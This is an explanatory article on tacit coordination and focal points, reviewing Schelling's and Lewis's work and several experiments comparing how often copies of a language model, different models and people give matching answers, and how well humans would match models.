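# How copies of a language model coordinate through shared focal points and conventions, and how humans fare as their partners

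## Focal points, conventions and how matching is measured

Tacit coordination means making choices that fit together without communicating. For example, two players in separate rooms might each have to name a whole number from 1 to 100. They win a prize only if they name the same number, and the prize is the same for every number. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have studied how people play such games. More recently, researchers have given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that two copies of the same model match each other far more often than two people do.

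Focal points matter in practice because people and models now act together in situations where nobody has time to confer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of search and rescue, where a human commander, autonomous drones and a planning program may all have to settle on the same spot. They will manage it only if one spot stands out to all of them as the natural choice.

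The number game is a pure coordination game, in which the players win only by making the same choice and every matching choice pays the same. Of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 win. Each winning pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own answer. Standard theory describes a game only by its payoffs, not by what the options are called, so it gives no reason to choose 1 over 37.

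Ballestero and colleagues show in a short proof that a strategy that doesn't depend on the options' names must give every option the same probability, here 1 in 100. Two players who both choose this way match once in a hundred tries on average. A player who chooses uniformly at random has a 1 in 100 chance of matching whatever the partner does. No player can guarantee a better chance, because every answer has a 1 in 100 chance of matching a partner who chooses uniformly at random.

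People do far better than one in a hundred. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) tried puzzles of this sort on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When he asked respondents to name heads or tails to match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When he asked them to write the same positive number as everyone else, with no upper limit, two-fifths wrote 1. He also told them to meet a stranger in New York without saying where, and an absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When they had to guess the time of the meeting too, nearly all of them chose noon.

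Schelling's explanation starts with a man who loses his wife in a department store. He gains nothing by predicting where she will go, since she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They each need to choose a place so obvious that they are sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called this a focal point, an option that players converge on because it stands out to all of them, even though the payoffs do not distinguish it from the others. To stand out, an option needs some prominence and must also be unique. One of his maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones.

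The same logic applies to numbers. Most people who simply pick a number say something like 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When they are trying to match, 1 becomes the most common answer because it is the smallest positive whole number. Favourites like 7 and 13 work less well because there are many of them and no good way to decide which is the most popular.

Game theorists of Schelling's day assumed that the names of the options should not affect a rational player's choice. Schelling argued that they should, because players who followed a theory that ignores names would do worse than people do without it. He also thought that only an experiment could show how well players would do at such a game, and that its result holds for the people who took part. In a 2005 interview with the Richmond Fed, he recalled that many of his respondents in the 1950s were students in New England, where men and women mostly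 attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, he said, and every train ran to Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central, according to Schelling.

### Conventions

Players face the number game only once, but many coordination problems recur. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how people solve recurring ones. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call stayed disconnected. Residents soon settled on having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. They could just as well have had the called party ring back, or the older of the two. The practice lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped.

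Lewis's first, rough definition concerns regularities in how a population behaves in a recurring situation. Such a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. The last condition makes conventions arbitrary, because a different regularity would have worked if people had expected that one. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account, together with the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

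People follow a convention because of precedent. They have seen it work, or heard that it does, and expect others to have had similar experiences, though not necessarily with the same cases. A driver who has crossed the United States and met only people driving on the right can infer that an oncoming stranger has seen the same, even if the two have never passed the same car. A focal point needs no precedent, so strangers can find one on their first attempt. Lewis connects the two ideas by treating precedent as one source of salience. For example, yesterday's meeting place stands out today because it worked yesterday. A convention can therefore begin with a focal point, luck or an explicit agreement, and then sustain itself through precedent.

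Precedent can also mislead. Suppose I rang you yesterday and rang back when the line dropped. Today you ring me, and the line drops again. Yesterday's precedent could mean that I should ring back again, or that the original caller should, which today is you. Lewis answers that people happen to notice mostly the same analogies and ignore the rest, and that a run of varied cases usually settles which analogy counts. Focal points and conventions are harder to tell apart in language models, because their training text records many human solutions to coordination problems. When a model answers "heads", it may be choosing what stands out or repeating what people have usually said.

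### Three kinds of salience and two explanations

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three ways a player might choose an answer that "stands out". Primary salience is the tendency to give the same answer as others with no incentive to match, as when two people both say 7 because it is what comes to mind. Secondary salience is choosing the answer one expects to come first to the other player's mind, so a player says 7 because the partner will probably think of it. Schelling salience is choosing by a rule that singles out one option, such as "take the smallest number", which gives 1 even if hardly anyone would think of 1 unprompted.

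Experimenters can distinguish these by changing the instructions. They ask people to pick any option they like, which measures primary salience, then pay them for guessing what someone else picked, which measures secondary salience. Another group plays the coordination game. If its answers resemble the guesses, secondary salience is enough to explain them. If many players choose an option that few people picked or guessed, they are following some rule.

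Two theories compete to explain why people succeed at matching. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some players don't think strategically and choose whatever appeals to them. Others expect this and choose the option most likely to appeal to those players, and still others reason about the second group. All of their choices therefore depend on primary salience, meaning how much an option appeals to the non-strategic players. In team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would serve everyone best if everyone followed it, and then follows it. Players can therefore choose an option that nobody likes, as long as it is clearly the odd one out.

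Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested team reasoning against level-by-level guessing in 2010, with questions that Aharon and colleagues later put to language models. Students in Amsterdam saw the set Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, in which Mannheim is the only city that is not a capital. Mannheim took 17 per cent of the answers when they guessed what others had picked and 44 per cent when they tried to coordinate, as team reasoning predicts. Students in Nottingham saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Paris took 51 per cent of their guesses and 61 per cent of their coordination attempts, as level-by-level guessing predicts. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people are good at sensing which way of thinking their own group will use.

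Gneezy and Rottenstreich take a less favorable view of people's use of focal points in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024). They gave business students in San Diego sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city on cards. Each student shuffled the cards so that position could not serve as a clue. Students earned $5 for matching. Another group had to find the item that differed from the others. The table shows the percentage who chose the Chinese city.

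| Set | Picking | Guessing | Coordinating | Finding the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |

The city is the odd one out in every row, and students easily saw this when asked to look for it. With obscure presidents and a lesser-known city, many used this to coordinate. When famous names were present, they stopped using it and went back to guessing what others would like, which gave them no common answer. The paper covers one student population and sets of only three items, but it identifies a condition under which people miss an obvious focal point.

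### Counting matches

To compare groups one needs a number. The usual one is the agreement rate, which many authors call the coordination index: the probability that two players drawn at random gave the same answer. If *n* people play and *m* of them give a particular answer, then

agreement rate = sum over all answers of *m*(*m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The denominator counts the ways to draw one player and then a different one, and each term *m*(*m* − 1) counts the draws in which both players gave that answer. If eight of ten people choose heads and two choose tails, heads contributes 8 × 7 = 56 and tails 2 × 1 = 2, out of 10 × 9 = 90, so the rate is 58/90, or 0.64. If all ten choose heads, the rate is 1. If they split five and five, it is 40/90, or 0.44, a little below one half because each player has four others on the same side and five on the opposite one. Schelling's 36 heads and 6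 tails give a rate of 0.75.

An agreement rate of 0.64 is much more impressive with fifty options than with two. The normalised index corrects for this by multiplying the agreement rate by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 on average and the highest possible score equals the number of options. An index of 2 is therefore the maximum for a coin but a poor score for a set of ten. The ten players with eight heads score 1.29 and Schelling's respondents about 1.5. In the San Diego experiment, the students who tried to coordinate scored 1.41 on the set with Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin, but only 0.98 on Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, which is about what random choice would give.

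Open questions such as "name a city" have no fixed number of options, so only the plain rate is useful for them. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, measured it for sixteen categories with 100 students at the University of East Anglia in England. When the students could write anything, the rate was 0.85 for sports, where football was the usual answer, 0.53 for flowers (rose), 0.42 for cities (London) and 0.18 for positive numbers, where 1 was again the most common choice. Giving the students a list of five options reliably increased matching only for metals. In six categories they matched more often without the list, though for four of those six the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. For cities, the list also changed the most common answer from London to Norwich, the university's own city.

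An agreement rate measures matching within one population, so two populations can each have a high rate without matching each other. The match rate for a mixed pair, a human and a language model playing together, is the share of people who give an answer times the share of model runs that give it, summed over all answers. In an invented example, a model always names 7, while 40 per cent of people name 1 and 10 per cent name 7. Two instances of the model then match every time, and a mixed pair matches 10 per cent of the time. The gap between the two rates, here 90 percentage points, is the model's coordination advantage with itself.

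### What a copy is

Copies of a language model are separately running instances of the same program. They have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text, so they also have the same training data. They often get the same prompt too. They share no memory, nothing one copy reads or writes reaches another, and each makes its own random draws. A model writes its answer piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability and then drawing one, and a setting called temperature controls how variable the draws are. Two copies with the same prompt therefore start from the same probabilities but can give different answers. If each picks heads with probability 0.9 and tails otherwise, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. At the lowest temperature, each copy almost always gives its most likely answer, so the copies almost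 always match, whether or not the prompt mentions a partner. A high agreement rate between copies can come from primary salience alone, which is why experimenters also need a condition that gives no reward for matching.

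## Naming the same city: copies, different models and humans compared

Ballestero and colleagues included such a condition when they asked people and models twelve open questions under three sets of instructions. The questions asked for a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a letter, a month, a positive number, a car manufacturer, a professional athlete, a geometric shape and a character trait. In the picking arm, players could give any valid answer. In the matching arm, a player earned a reward only by giving the same answer as a partner. In the differing arm, a divergence game, a player earned the reward only by giving a different answer from the partner's.

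On 24 November 2025 the researchers recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned each to one arm. Everyone received a dollar and could win another. In the matching arm, people won the second dollar if they agreed with a random partner on one randomly chosen question. In the same month the researchers asked 16 language models each question 50 times in each arm, for a total of 28,800 answers. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to commercial ones such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models earned no money, but their prompt described the same rule for winning a reward.

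The table shows the percentage of pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over the questions. The figures for models are also averaged over all 16 models or all pairs of them. In the last column, a low figure means success.

| Pair | Picking | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary algorithmic monoculture" for the similarity that models show with no incentive, by analogy with primary salience, and "strategic algorithmic monoculture" for the way models raise or lower that similarity in response to incentives. Both people and models agree more when matching is rewarded and less when differing is rewarded.

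### Where the copies' advantage comes from

Copies agreed 44 points more often than people when players had no reason to agree, and 41 points more often when they did. The incentive to match added 17 points for people, 16 for pairs of different models and 14 for copies. The copies' lead therefore existed before any player thought about a partner, and thinking about a partner helped models no more than it helped people.

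Counting in points slightly understates the copies' gain, because they had less room to improve. They closed a third of the distance between their picking rate and 100 per cent, while people closed a fifth of theirs. Only the models' matching prompt included an instruction to think thoroughly before answering, so the 14 points combine the effect of the reward with the effect of that instruction.

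The models differed a lot from one another, which the averages don't show. Twelve of the 16 agreed with their copies more often when matching than when picking, three agreed less often, and one didn't change. The table shows six of the 16 models, with the people for comparison.

| Model | Picking | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89 | 79 | 26 |
| Phi-4 | 69 | 65 | 28 |
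| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 85 | 12 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 37 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 27 | 39 | 12 |
| People | 14 | 31 | 4 |

Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet matched less often when they were trying to match. One plausible reason is that they started to deliberate. The model wrote no reasoning in the picking arm and about 4,000 sentences of it in the matching arm. The two other models whose agreement fell, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4, also went from almost no written reasoning to thousands of sentences. A copy that answers at once gives its most likely answer nearly every time, whereas copies that first weigh several candidates can settle on different ones. Deliberation can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3.3 also began to reason only in the matching arm and its agreement rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

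Copies of DeepSeek 8B, the smallest DeepSeek model, were the only ones that didn't match significantly more often than people. Gemma 3 27B gave almost the same answers whatever the instructions, and its copies agreed 93 per cent of the time even when they were supposed to differ.

### Why the models changed to the number 1

It helps to look at the answers as well as the agreement rate, because the answers can change completely while the rate stays the same. When the models picked a positive number freely, 7 was the most common answer, at 37 per cent, and 1 came fourth, at 5.8 per cent. When they tried to match, 78.8 per cent of answers were 1. Primary salience can't explain the jump, because 1 was not the most common answer when the models picked freely. Schelling's rule of taking the smallest number does explain it, and Ballestero and colleagues read the shift as a sign of Schelling salience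 in models.

The models' answers to the letter question also converged, but they split between two letters. E rose from 7.8 to 50.1 per cent of answers, presumably because it is the most common letter in English text, while A, the first letter of the alphabet, took 46.3 per cent. Each rule gives a single answer, but a copy that chooses the most common letter fails to match a partner that chooses the first.

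The people in the experiment followed Schelling's rule less closely than the models did. They chose 2 most often, both when picking (20 per cent) and when matching (33 per cent). The share choosing 1 rose from 9 per cent when picking to 22 per cent when matching.

The models' written reasoning changed even more than their answers. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the strategy in each piece of reasoning without knowing which arm it came from. From the picking arm to the matching arm, the share of texts that reasoned about what the other player would find obvious, or about which option was uniquely suited to coordination, rose by 68 points, while agreement rose by 14. Agreement rose less because the answer a model would have picked anyway is often the focal one too. For car manufacturer, for example, 92 per cent of the models' answers were already Toyota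 when they were picking, so reasoning about coordination could hardly raise agreement.

### A person paired with a model

The experiment paired people with people and models with models, but Ballestero and colleagues list each group's five most common answers and their shares. We can use these shares to estimate how often a person would have matched a model. This estimate is our own, and it applies the match rate for mixed pairs described earlier to each question. For the city question in the matching arm, New York contributes 0.50 × 0.271, Paris 0.23 × 0.533 and London 0.04 × 0.095, for an estimated match rate of 0.26.

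| Question | People's top answer | Models' top answer | Estimated match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | rose (84%) | rose (94%) | 79% |
| Colour | blue (60%) | blue (82%) | 54% |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | 37% |
| Food | pizza (43%) | pizza (75%) | 34% |
| Shape | square (49%) | circle (63%) | 27% |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | 26% |
| Car manufacturer | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) | 23% |
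| Character trait | honesty (32%) | honesty (57%) | 20% |
| Positive number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) | 17% |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | 16% |
| Athlete | Michael Jordan (28%) | LeBron James (37%) | 12% |
| Disease | cancer (51%) | influenza (33%) | 12% |

The average is 30 per cent. Answers outside the top five could add little more than one percentage point, because the models rarely gave such answers. The same calculation for the picking arm gives at least 15 per cent.

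On these questions, people matched each other 31 per cent of the time and would have matched a model about as often (30 per cent). A model would have matched its copy 72 per cent of the time, a coordination advantage of about 42 points over being paired with a person.

People and models had the same favourite answer on only four of the twelve questions: blue, rose, pizza and honesty. On those four, a person does better with a model than with another person, because models choose the shared favourite more often. Someone who says pizza matches 43 per cent of people and 75 per cent of model answers. On the disease question, a person does better with another person. Someone who says cancer matches half of the people but only 16 per cent of model answers.

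The incentive to match made people's and models' answers differ on two questions. Without it, both groups picked A most often as a letter and the triangle most often as a shape. When trying to match, people stayed with A while the models split between A and E, and people switched to the square while the models switched to the circle. On the month question, many people chose November, probably because they took part in late November, whereas most models answered January, the first month of the year.

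A model that learned people's habits and always gave their top answer would match them 49 per cent of the time on average, while a person who always gave the models' top answer would match them 64 per cent of the time. Both figures are averages of the shares in the table and assume that the other side's answers don't change. The person gains more because the models are more predictable. A person who knew which of the 16 models was their partner could presumably do even better.

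These estimates assume that neither side adapts to the other. The people believed their partner was another participant, and the models' prompt described the partner as another LLM. People who know their partner is a chatbot might answer differently.

### When copies have to differ

The similarity that helps copies match makes it hard for them to differ. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, two copies with the same prompt match with probability

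*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

In a matching game with a prize of 1, this sum is each copy's expected payoff. In a divergence game, the expected payoff is 1 minus the sum.

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so one of its probabilities is 1, the rest are 0, and the sum is 1. Two copies of it always match, even when they are trying to differ. Ballestero and colleagues state this as a corollary of their simple model of algorithmic players, and it holds however capable the language model is. If one copy picks an obscure city to avoid matching its partner, the other follows the same reasoning and picks the same city.

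Copies can avoid this problem by receiving different inputs, such as different names or roles, or by choosing at random. For a player who can choose at random, the divergence game is easier than the matching game. A player who picks uniformly among *n* options has an expected payoff of (*n* − 1)/*n* in the divergence game whatever the partner does, which is 11/12 for the months of the year. The same method wins the matching game only once in twelve.

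The language models in the experiment weren't deterministic, but they behaved somewhat as the corollary predicts. When asked to differ, copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for people. The models avoided the obvious choices but often settled on the same less obvious ones. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up about a sixth of their answers for city, Q a third for letter, and September 30 per cent for month. People's most common answers still included obvious ones such as pizza, cancer and the rose, but no food or disease made up as much as 10 per cent of the answers in its category.

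*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that share a model and have to divide up work. When these agents act only on what they observe, they commit to the same option.

Ballestero and colleagues ran several follow-up experiments to find the cause. To test whether the models knew too few cities to vary their answers, they asked each one to list 100 valid answers to every question, or all of them where fewer exist. Nearly all the models could do this. The researchers then asked each model to choose one item from its own list uniformly at random. Two copies following this instruction agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half the rate in the ordinary differing arm, where they had to find their own strategy. Perfectly random choice from identical lists of that length would give about 2 per cent, so the models were still poor at choosing at random.

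In the most successful arrangement, one copy chose at random from its list and the other had the ordinary instruction to differ. They agreed only 4 per cent of the time, the same rate as humans. Copies of these models can therefore avoid each other just by being given different instructions.

Another test varied the temperature. At the lowest setting each model allowed, copies agreed significantly more often in all three arms. At the highest, they agreed less often in all three, but those differences could have been due to chance. Raising the temperature therefore makes copies better at differing but worse at matching. At both extremes, copies still matched more often than people in the matching arm and differed less often than people in the differing arm.

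The researchers also tried to make the copies less alike by giving each one the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of 50 human participants, with instructions to answer as that person would. Agreement moved towards the human figures in all three arms, but the copies still did much worse than people at differing. For pairs of different models, these personas didn't help with differing and made matching worse.

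### What difference it makes to know the partner

A player who reasons about what the partner will find obvious should consider who the partner is. Ballestero and colleagues therefore repeated the matching and differing arms with two new versions of the prompt. The original had described the partner as another LLM. One new version described the partner as another person using an identical copy of the model, and the other said only "another person".

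| Partner in the prompt | Change when matching | Change when differing |
|---|---|---|
| Person using an identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Another person | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |

The figures are changes in how often copies agreed, and none is statistically significant. The two changes under the copy label are increases, but they are tiny compared with the 41-point gap between copies and people. Non-reasoning models, which don't work through a problem in writing before they answer, did gain substantially from the copy label in the differing arm, where they had been doing worst, but reasoning models didn't.

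When the prompt described the partner as a copy, the models' reasoning clearly changed, but their choices stayed much the same. The models looked for a uniquely suitable answer in many more of their reasoning texts in the matching arm, and mentioned choosing at random in more of those in the differing arm.

Copies agree with each other about equally often whatever the prompt calls their partner. This doesn't show whether the label would help a model coordinate with a human, because the test measures only agreement between copies. If every copy switched from Paris to New York when told its partner was a person, the copies would agree as often as before but match actual people more often.

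### Shared bias or coordination

An informal test on the forum LessWrong prompted a dispute about what this kind of matching amounts to. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, the poster gave 75 short prompts to five models from different developers: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The poster told each model that it was playing a coordination game with other AI models and would score a point for each one that gave an identical answer. GPT-5 averaged 1.84 points per prompt out of a possible 4, and the other models averaged between 1.64 and 1.71. On average, two of these models matched on about 43 per cent of the prompts.

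All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" to "A minor lake". Four of the five named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. Their answers matched less well on other prompts. Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model, and "llama" for an animal when the others said dog or cat. The models gave five different answers to "A rich man", including "a poor man" and "nothing". One commenter took this as a sign that the format had confused them. The poster disagreed, saying the models' reasoning showed that they understood the game but sometimes found no obvious answer.

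The 43 per cent is lower than the 53 per cent that Ballestero and colleagues found for pairs of different models, and the prompts may well explain the difference. They ranged from concrete requests to abstract ones such as "A surprising word", and the models did worse on the more open-ended ones than the poster had expected.

Another commenter objected that this was shared bias and not coordination. The commenter argued that the models were repeating patterns common to their training data without thinking about each other, and that the test couldn't distinguish the two because it had no human baseline or control condition. The poster replied with an excerpt from Claude's reasoning in which it looked for a "schelling point answer", although the prompt never used the term. The poster also agreed that it would be useful to see how the models answered a prompt that didn't mention scoring or other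 players.

The picking arm is that missing condition, and its results support the commenter on most of the effect. Different models agreed 37 per cent of the time with no incentive and 53 per cent with one, so shared habits could by themselves produce about seven-tenths of the matching. The proportion is four-fifths for copies and less than half for people. Shared bias does not explain the remaining 16 points between different models. It also does not explain the move from 7 to 1, because a model that only repeated its habits would have kept saying 7.

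It is harder to settle whether that remainder counts as mutual reasoning. A model could answer 1 because it worked out that 1 is the unique smallest number, or because it learned from its training text that people say 1 in Schelling's game. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since both would produce the same shift between picking and matching. The result of the LessWrong prompt about numbers is a hint that models don't simply apply the smallest-number rule. All five models chose 7, the popular favourite, from the numbers 1 to 10, even though the smallest number was still 1.

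### Newer models

All 16 models in the experiment were available by November 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the commercial ones. The best evidence on whether their successors are as alike is Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), which put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered each request eight times in one word. The requests didn't mention a partner, so the study amounts to a large picking arm.

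The models mostly gave the same answers. Oak made up 95 per cent of answers for a tree, hammer 95 per cent for a tool and rose 92 per cent for a flower. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63 per cent. Two answers drawn at random from such a category match at least 40 per cent of the time, since 0.63 squared is 0.40 and matches on less common answers can only add to that. This is close to the 37 per cent that Ballestero and colleagues measured for different models, although the categories differ.

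Copies of the same model still agree with each other more often than different models do. When asked eight times to name something in a category, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 1.7 different answers on average and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 1.5. Some models consistently give an answer that most other models don't. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight attempts, while the usual model answer was cheddar, so a copy of Claude Fable 5 would match it every time but most other models would not.

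Parikh also found that most of the main model families, including GPT, Gemini and Grok, have become more typical with successive releases, while the latest Claude generation has partly gone the other way. When Parikh turned off reasoning in 25 models that allow this, 22 gave less conventional answers. This complicates the suggestion that deliberation made Claude 4 Sonnet's copies less uniform, but both effects may occur, since a model's similarity to other models and the agreement among its own copies are different measures.

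In the census, Parikh also requested a temperature of 0, but only 58 of the 105 models became less variable. The setting made no difference to the remaining 47, among them all the Claude models, GPT-5 and its successors. Users can't make those models into the deterministic copies of the corollary just by changing that setting.

To compare models with people, Parikh used an older study in which American undergraduates listed members of a category, and counted only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. Parikh then gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full data on the students. The top answer took 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the students' answers, and the two groups had the same top answer in 5 of the 14 categories. The proportion was similar in Ballestero and colleagues'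 study, where models and people shared a favourite on five of twelve questions when picking and four when matching. Parikh's comparison is rough, because the student data date from around 2004 and each student listed many items, but it suggests that newer models still concentrate on favourites that are often not people's favourites. For example, two-thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while the models named it in only two of 820 answers.

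### Where the similarity arises in training

Parikh traced the concentration through training in several open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. A base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and later stages train it to prefer some answers over others. For the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the usual answer of the 105 models rose from 23 per cent in the base model to 54 per cent after fine-tuning, then stayed between 54 and 58 per cent through the later stages.

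Part of that rise only reflects the base model learning to answer questions at all. Parikh found that the base models' probabilities already ranked the usual answer first among about six leading candidates in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. The models seem to get their favourite answers from shared training text, and fine-tuning makes them give those answers consistently. Different models can therefore agree without being designed to, and copies agree more because they have exactly the same weights.

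### Copies with different prompts

Two copies of a model are alike when they share both weights and a prompt, but most copies that meet in practice will have different instructions. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with a word-matching game. Two instances of a model each received a profession and the same list of four words in random order. One word suited the first profession, one suited the second, one was loosely connected to both, and one was a common word with no connection to either. The instances had to choose the same word without communicating.

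The best choice depended on which players knew the other's profession, and the prompt told each player exactly what the other knew. If both knew both professions, the natural focal point was the word connected to both. If only the first player knew the other's profession, the first should have chosen the word that suited the second, who had no reason to choose any other. If neither knew the other's profession, the unrelated common word was the only one that favoured neither player.

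Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other 13 models, mostly small and open, failed in more than half of the games even when both players knew, either because they chose different words or because they both chose a word that suited only one of them. When only one player knew, the mistake was usually that player's. It chose the word for its own profession or the word connected to both, although its partner had no way to work out either. When neither knew, most models almost never matched on the common word unless the prompt asked them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that request.

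Rocca and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models losing track of what the partner knows, for example by treating their own profession as common knowledge. These failures limit how far the 72 per cent applies to copies in other settings. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, a copy could match its partner by giving the answer it found most obvious, because the partner had read the same words. When each prompt gives a different profession, the most obvious answer differs between the two copies, so each has to work out what the other sees.

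## The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions: when models and humans find different answers obvious

Two copies can also receive prompts that differ only in the order of the options. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options this way when they gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, had earlier put 14 of these questions to about 50 people in Amsterdam and the other 14 to about 50 people in Nottingham.

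As in other experiments on salience, players either picked any option they liked, guessed what a partner chose, or tried to coordinate with the partner. Each option was worth points, for example 10 for every option on the list. Players earned the points for the option they chose, but when guessing or coordinating they had to succeed to earn them. The people had other people as partners, while the models' prompt described the partner as another LLM. Each model answered each question 90 times under each instruction, 30 times in each of three random orders.

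The main analysis covers seven models that anyone can download: three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, two of Qwen with 72 billion, and a small and a large version of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Aharon and colleagues chose them because they show their full reasoning, though all are well behind today's leading commercial models.

The table gives the normalised index, on which random choice scores 1 on average. Every question discussed below has five options, so the highest score is 5, and a score of 2.5 means that half of all pairs match. Here the models received only the basic instructions.

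| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly did better than chance when they picked freely, but they improved a lot when they tried to match. In Nottingham their score rose by 0.98 between picking and coordinating, while Llama's rose by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. The models scored much higher than people when picking, but people nearly or entirely caught up when coordinating. On the open naming questions, by contrast, the incentive to match helped people and models about equally.

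### One family or several

For the Llama and Qwen columns, Aharon and colleagues pooled all the answers from each family and then calculated the index. Two answers drawn from the Llama pool come from the same model about a third of the time and from different versions otherwise. The Qwen pool has only two versions, so about half of its pairs come from copies of the same model.

When Aharon and colleagues instead analysed the seven models together, people clearly beat the models at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham, and the models stayed competitive only in Amsterdam. To see why mixing model families lowers the score, suppose every Llama answer is A and every Qwen answer is B. Two answers from the same family always match, but two answers drawn from an equal mixture match only half the time.

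Aharon and colleagues conclude that using models from a single family improves coordination because their answers vary less. Their appendix adds that people beat the single families at guessing and coordinating in the Nottingham data, but the scores in the table don't support this. Llama scores higher than people under both instructions, and Qwen scores lower only at coordinating, by 0.04. The appendix also plots GPT-oss as a family of its own, which the table leaves out, and its scores may explain the claim.

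Developers can't always choose a single model family. Aharon and colleagues point out that an agent in real use often has to work with models its developer neither knows nor controls.

### Saturday night, Florida and Ontario

Three Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps between people and the mixed group of models. One asked for a choice between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when they guessed or coordinated. The models mostly split between two answers. When people picked freely, they followed their own preferences and spread across all five options, so the models matched each other more often than people did under that instruction.

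Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida by a large margin, and Aharon and colleagues suggest that its beaches and theme parks make it the best known of the five. No option seemed to stand out for the models, which almost always chose the first one listed.

Aharon and colleagues then tried a different prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely unlike the others. The models switched to Ontario, the only Canadian province among four American states. When they were trying to coordinate, they scored 2.86, almost the same as the people's 2.88, but they agreed on a different answer from the one people chose.

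Suppose, as a rough approximation, that 75 per cent of people say Florida, 75 per cent of model answers are Ontario, and the remaining answers in each group are spread evenly over the other four options. Both groups would then have an index of 2.89, very close to their real scores. Two people would match 58 per cent of the time, as would two models. A person and a model would match 11 per cent of the time, which is less than the 20 per cent expected from random choice.

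The normalised index misses this failure because, like the agreement rate, it measures matching only within one group.

The third question shows the same problem. The things to win were champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. People coordinated on money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The odd-one-out prompt raised the models' score to 3.25, but mostly because they chose "nothing", the only option that isn't a prize, so a person who said "money" would have done no better with them than before.

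Models sometimes find an option unique for a reason few people would think of. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000, the obvious exception. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Like Schelling's rule about the smallest number, their rule singles out one option, but it works only with a partner who also checks which years are prime.

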